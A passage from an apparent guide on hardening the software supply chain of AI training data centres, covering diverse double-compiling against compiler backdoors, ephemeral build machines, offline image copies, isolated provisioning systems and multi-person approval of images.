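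David A. Wheeler worked out a test for this, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It uses a second compiler from a different developer. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its source code and $B$ the second compiler, and write $A(s)$ for the program that $A$ produces from $s$. The tester first compiles the source with the second compiler:

$$X=B(s).$$

$X$ and $A$ contain different instructions, because $B$ translates code in its own way. But they come from the same source, so they should do the same job. The tester then gives both of them that source again and checks whether

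$$X(s)=A(s).$$

If the two results are identical, $A$ matches its source. If $A$ contains a change like Thompson's, it adds the change to $A(s)$, while $X(s)$ stays clean. The second compiler may contain malware of its own, as long as that malware does not tamper with $s$ in the same way. The test also depends on reproducible builds, because the compiler must give the same output every time.

Wheeler applied the test successfully to GCC, the main compiler for Linux, and also used it to detect a small Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted. The test can't find a backdoor that is visible in the compiler's source code, because both results would contain it. It also requires source code, and much of NVIDIA's software for its accelerators comes only as compiled programs, so an AI company has to trust NVIDIA for that part of the image.

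No confirmed attack appears to have used a compiler that hides itself as Thompson's did, but simpler versions have happened. In 2015 app developers in China downloaded altered copies of Apple's programming tools, later named XcodeGhost, which put malicious code into the apps they built. An operator would do better to protect the build server and pin package versions before worrying about the compiler.

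### Short-lived build machines and offline copies

A short-lived build machine starts from a clean image, runs one build and is then destroyed. Malware like SUNSPOT would be destroyed with it. Running each step in its own environment also helps, because a compromised tool in one step can't steal the credentials for another. LiteLLM blamed the March attack partly on running every step in one shared environment.

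These machines build whatever source they receive, which is why LiteLLM's new pipeline did not prevent the October attack. Many also reuse stored files from earlier builds to save time, and an intruder who alters those files can affect later builds. The build machines' own image needs protection too. The operator should make it separately from the images those machines produce, because otherwise a compromised image could be used to build its own replacement.

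Offline copies let the operator return to an earlier image after discovering a bad one. For each approved image, the operator stores the image, its source packages and their hashes on disconnected or write-once media. At least one copy has to predate the compromise. When the SolarWinds Orion compromise was discovered in December 2020, an Orion customer would have needed a copy at least nine months old. Keeping a 20-gigabyte image every month for two years takes only 480 gigabytes. The operator should add recent security fixes to an old image before connecting any host that uses it.

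### Protecting the provisioning system

The provisioning system is probably the most valuable target in the data centre, because it can write to every host's disk. An intruder who controls it can wait for the next scheduled rebuild instead of spreading from host to host.

The system that installs images should run on its own servers and network, and accept administrators' connections only from a few machines used for nothing else. It should not use the company's ordinary login system, since intruders who copy that system's account database would then have the administrators' passwords. Bardas and colleagues put the controller of their server-replacement system on an internal network isolated from the public one, and encrypted its messages to the servers.

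Isolation may fail, so the provisioning system should not be able to approve the images it installs. A separate machine signs the images, and each host checks the signature with keys that the provisioning system can't change. An intruder who controls the provisioning system could then install only approved images. They might choose an old one with a known flaw, so the hosts should also refuse versions below a set minimum.

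The provisioning system usually has passwords for the servers' BMCs, because it has to restart the servers. An intruder with those passwords might turn off the signature checks. A small intermediary system can hold the passwords instead and pass on only requests to restart a server or boot it from the network.

The intermediary can also limit how many hosts restart each day. A 14-day cycle for 2,048 hosts needs about 146 rebuilds a day. With a limit of 300 a day, an intruder would need nearly seven days to wipe or reinstall the whole fleet, which gives the operator time to notice. An emergency rebuild would exceed the limit, so two people should be able to raise the limit if both agree.

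The provisioning system needs rebuilding too, but it should not rebuild itself, because a compromised copy could reinstall the intruder's foothold. Having two provisioning servers rebuild each other is little better, since the first to be compromised can infect the other. The operator should boot the server from offline, read-only media, wipe it and install an image that came from outside the provisioning system. The list of hosts and settings should come from a reviewed repository, not from the old disk. The operator then checks the firmware and replaces every credential the server held. Weekly rebuilds are practical because running hosts don't depend on the provisioning system, so it can be out of service for a few hours without stopping any training.

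At least two people other than the one who prepared it should approve each new image. Each should use a separate hardware key, because the LiteLLM intruder submitted and approved the same release with stolen tokens. They should approve the image's exact hash, since an intruder could attach a familiar name or version number to a different file. Before signing, they need to see which packages changed and why, whether independent builds matched, and how the trial hosts behaved. An urgent security fix can have a shorter trial, but it should still need at least two approvals.
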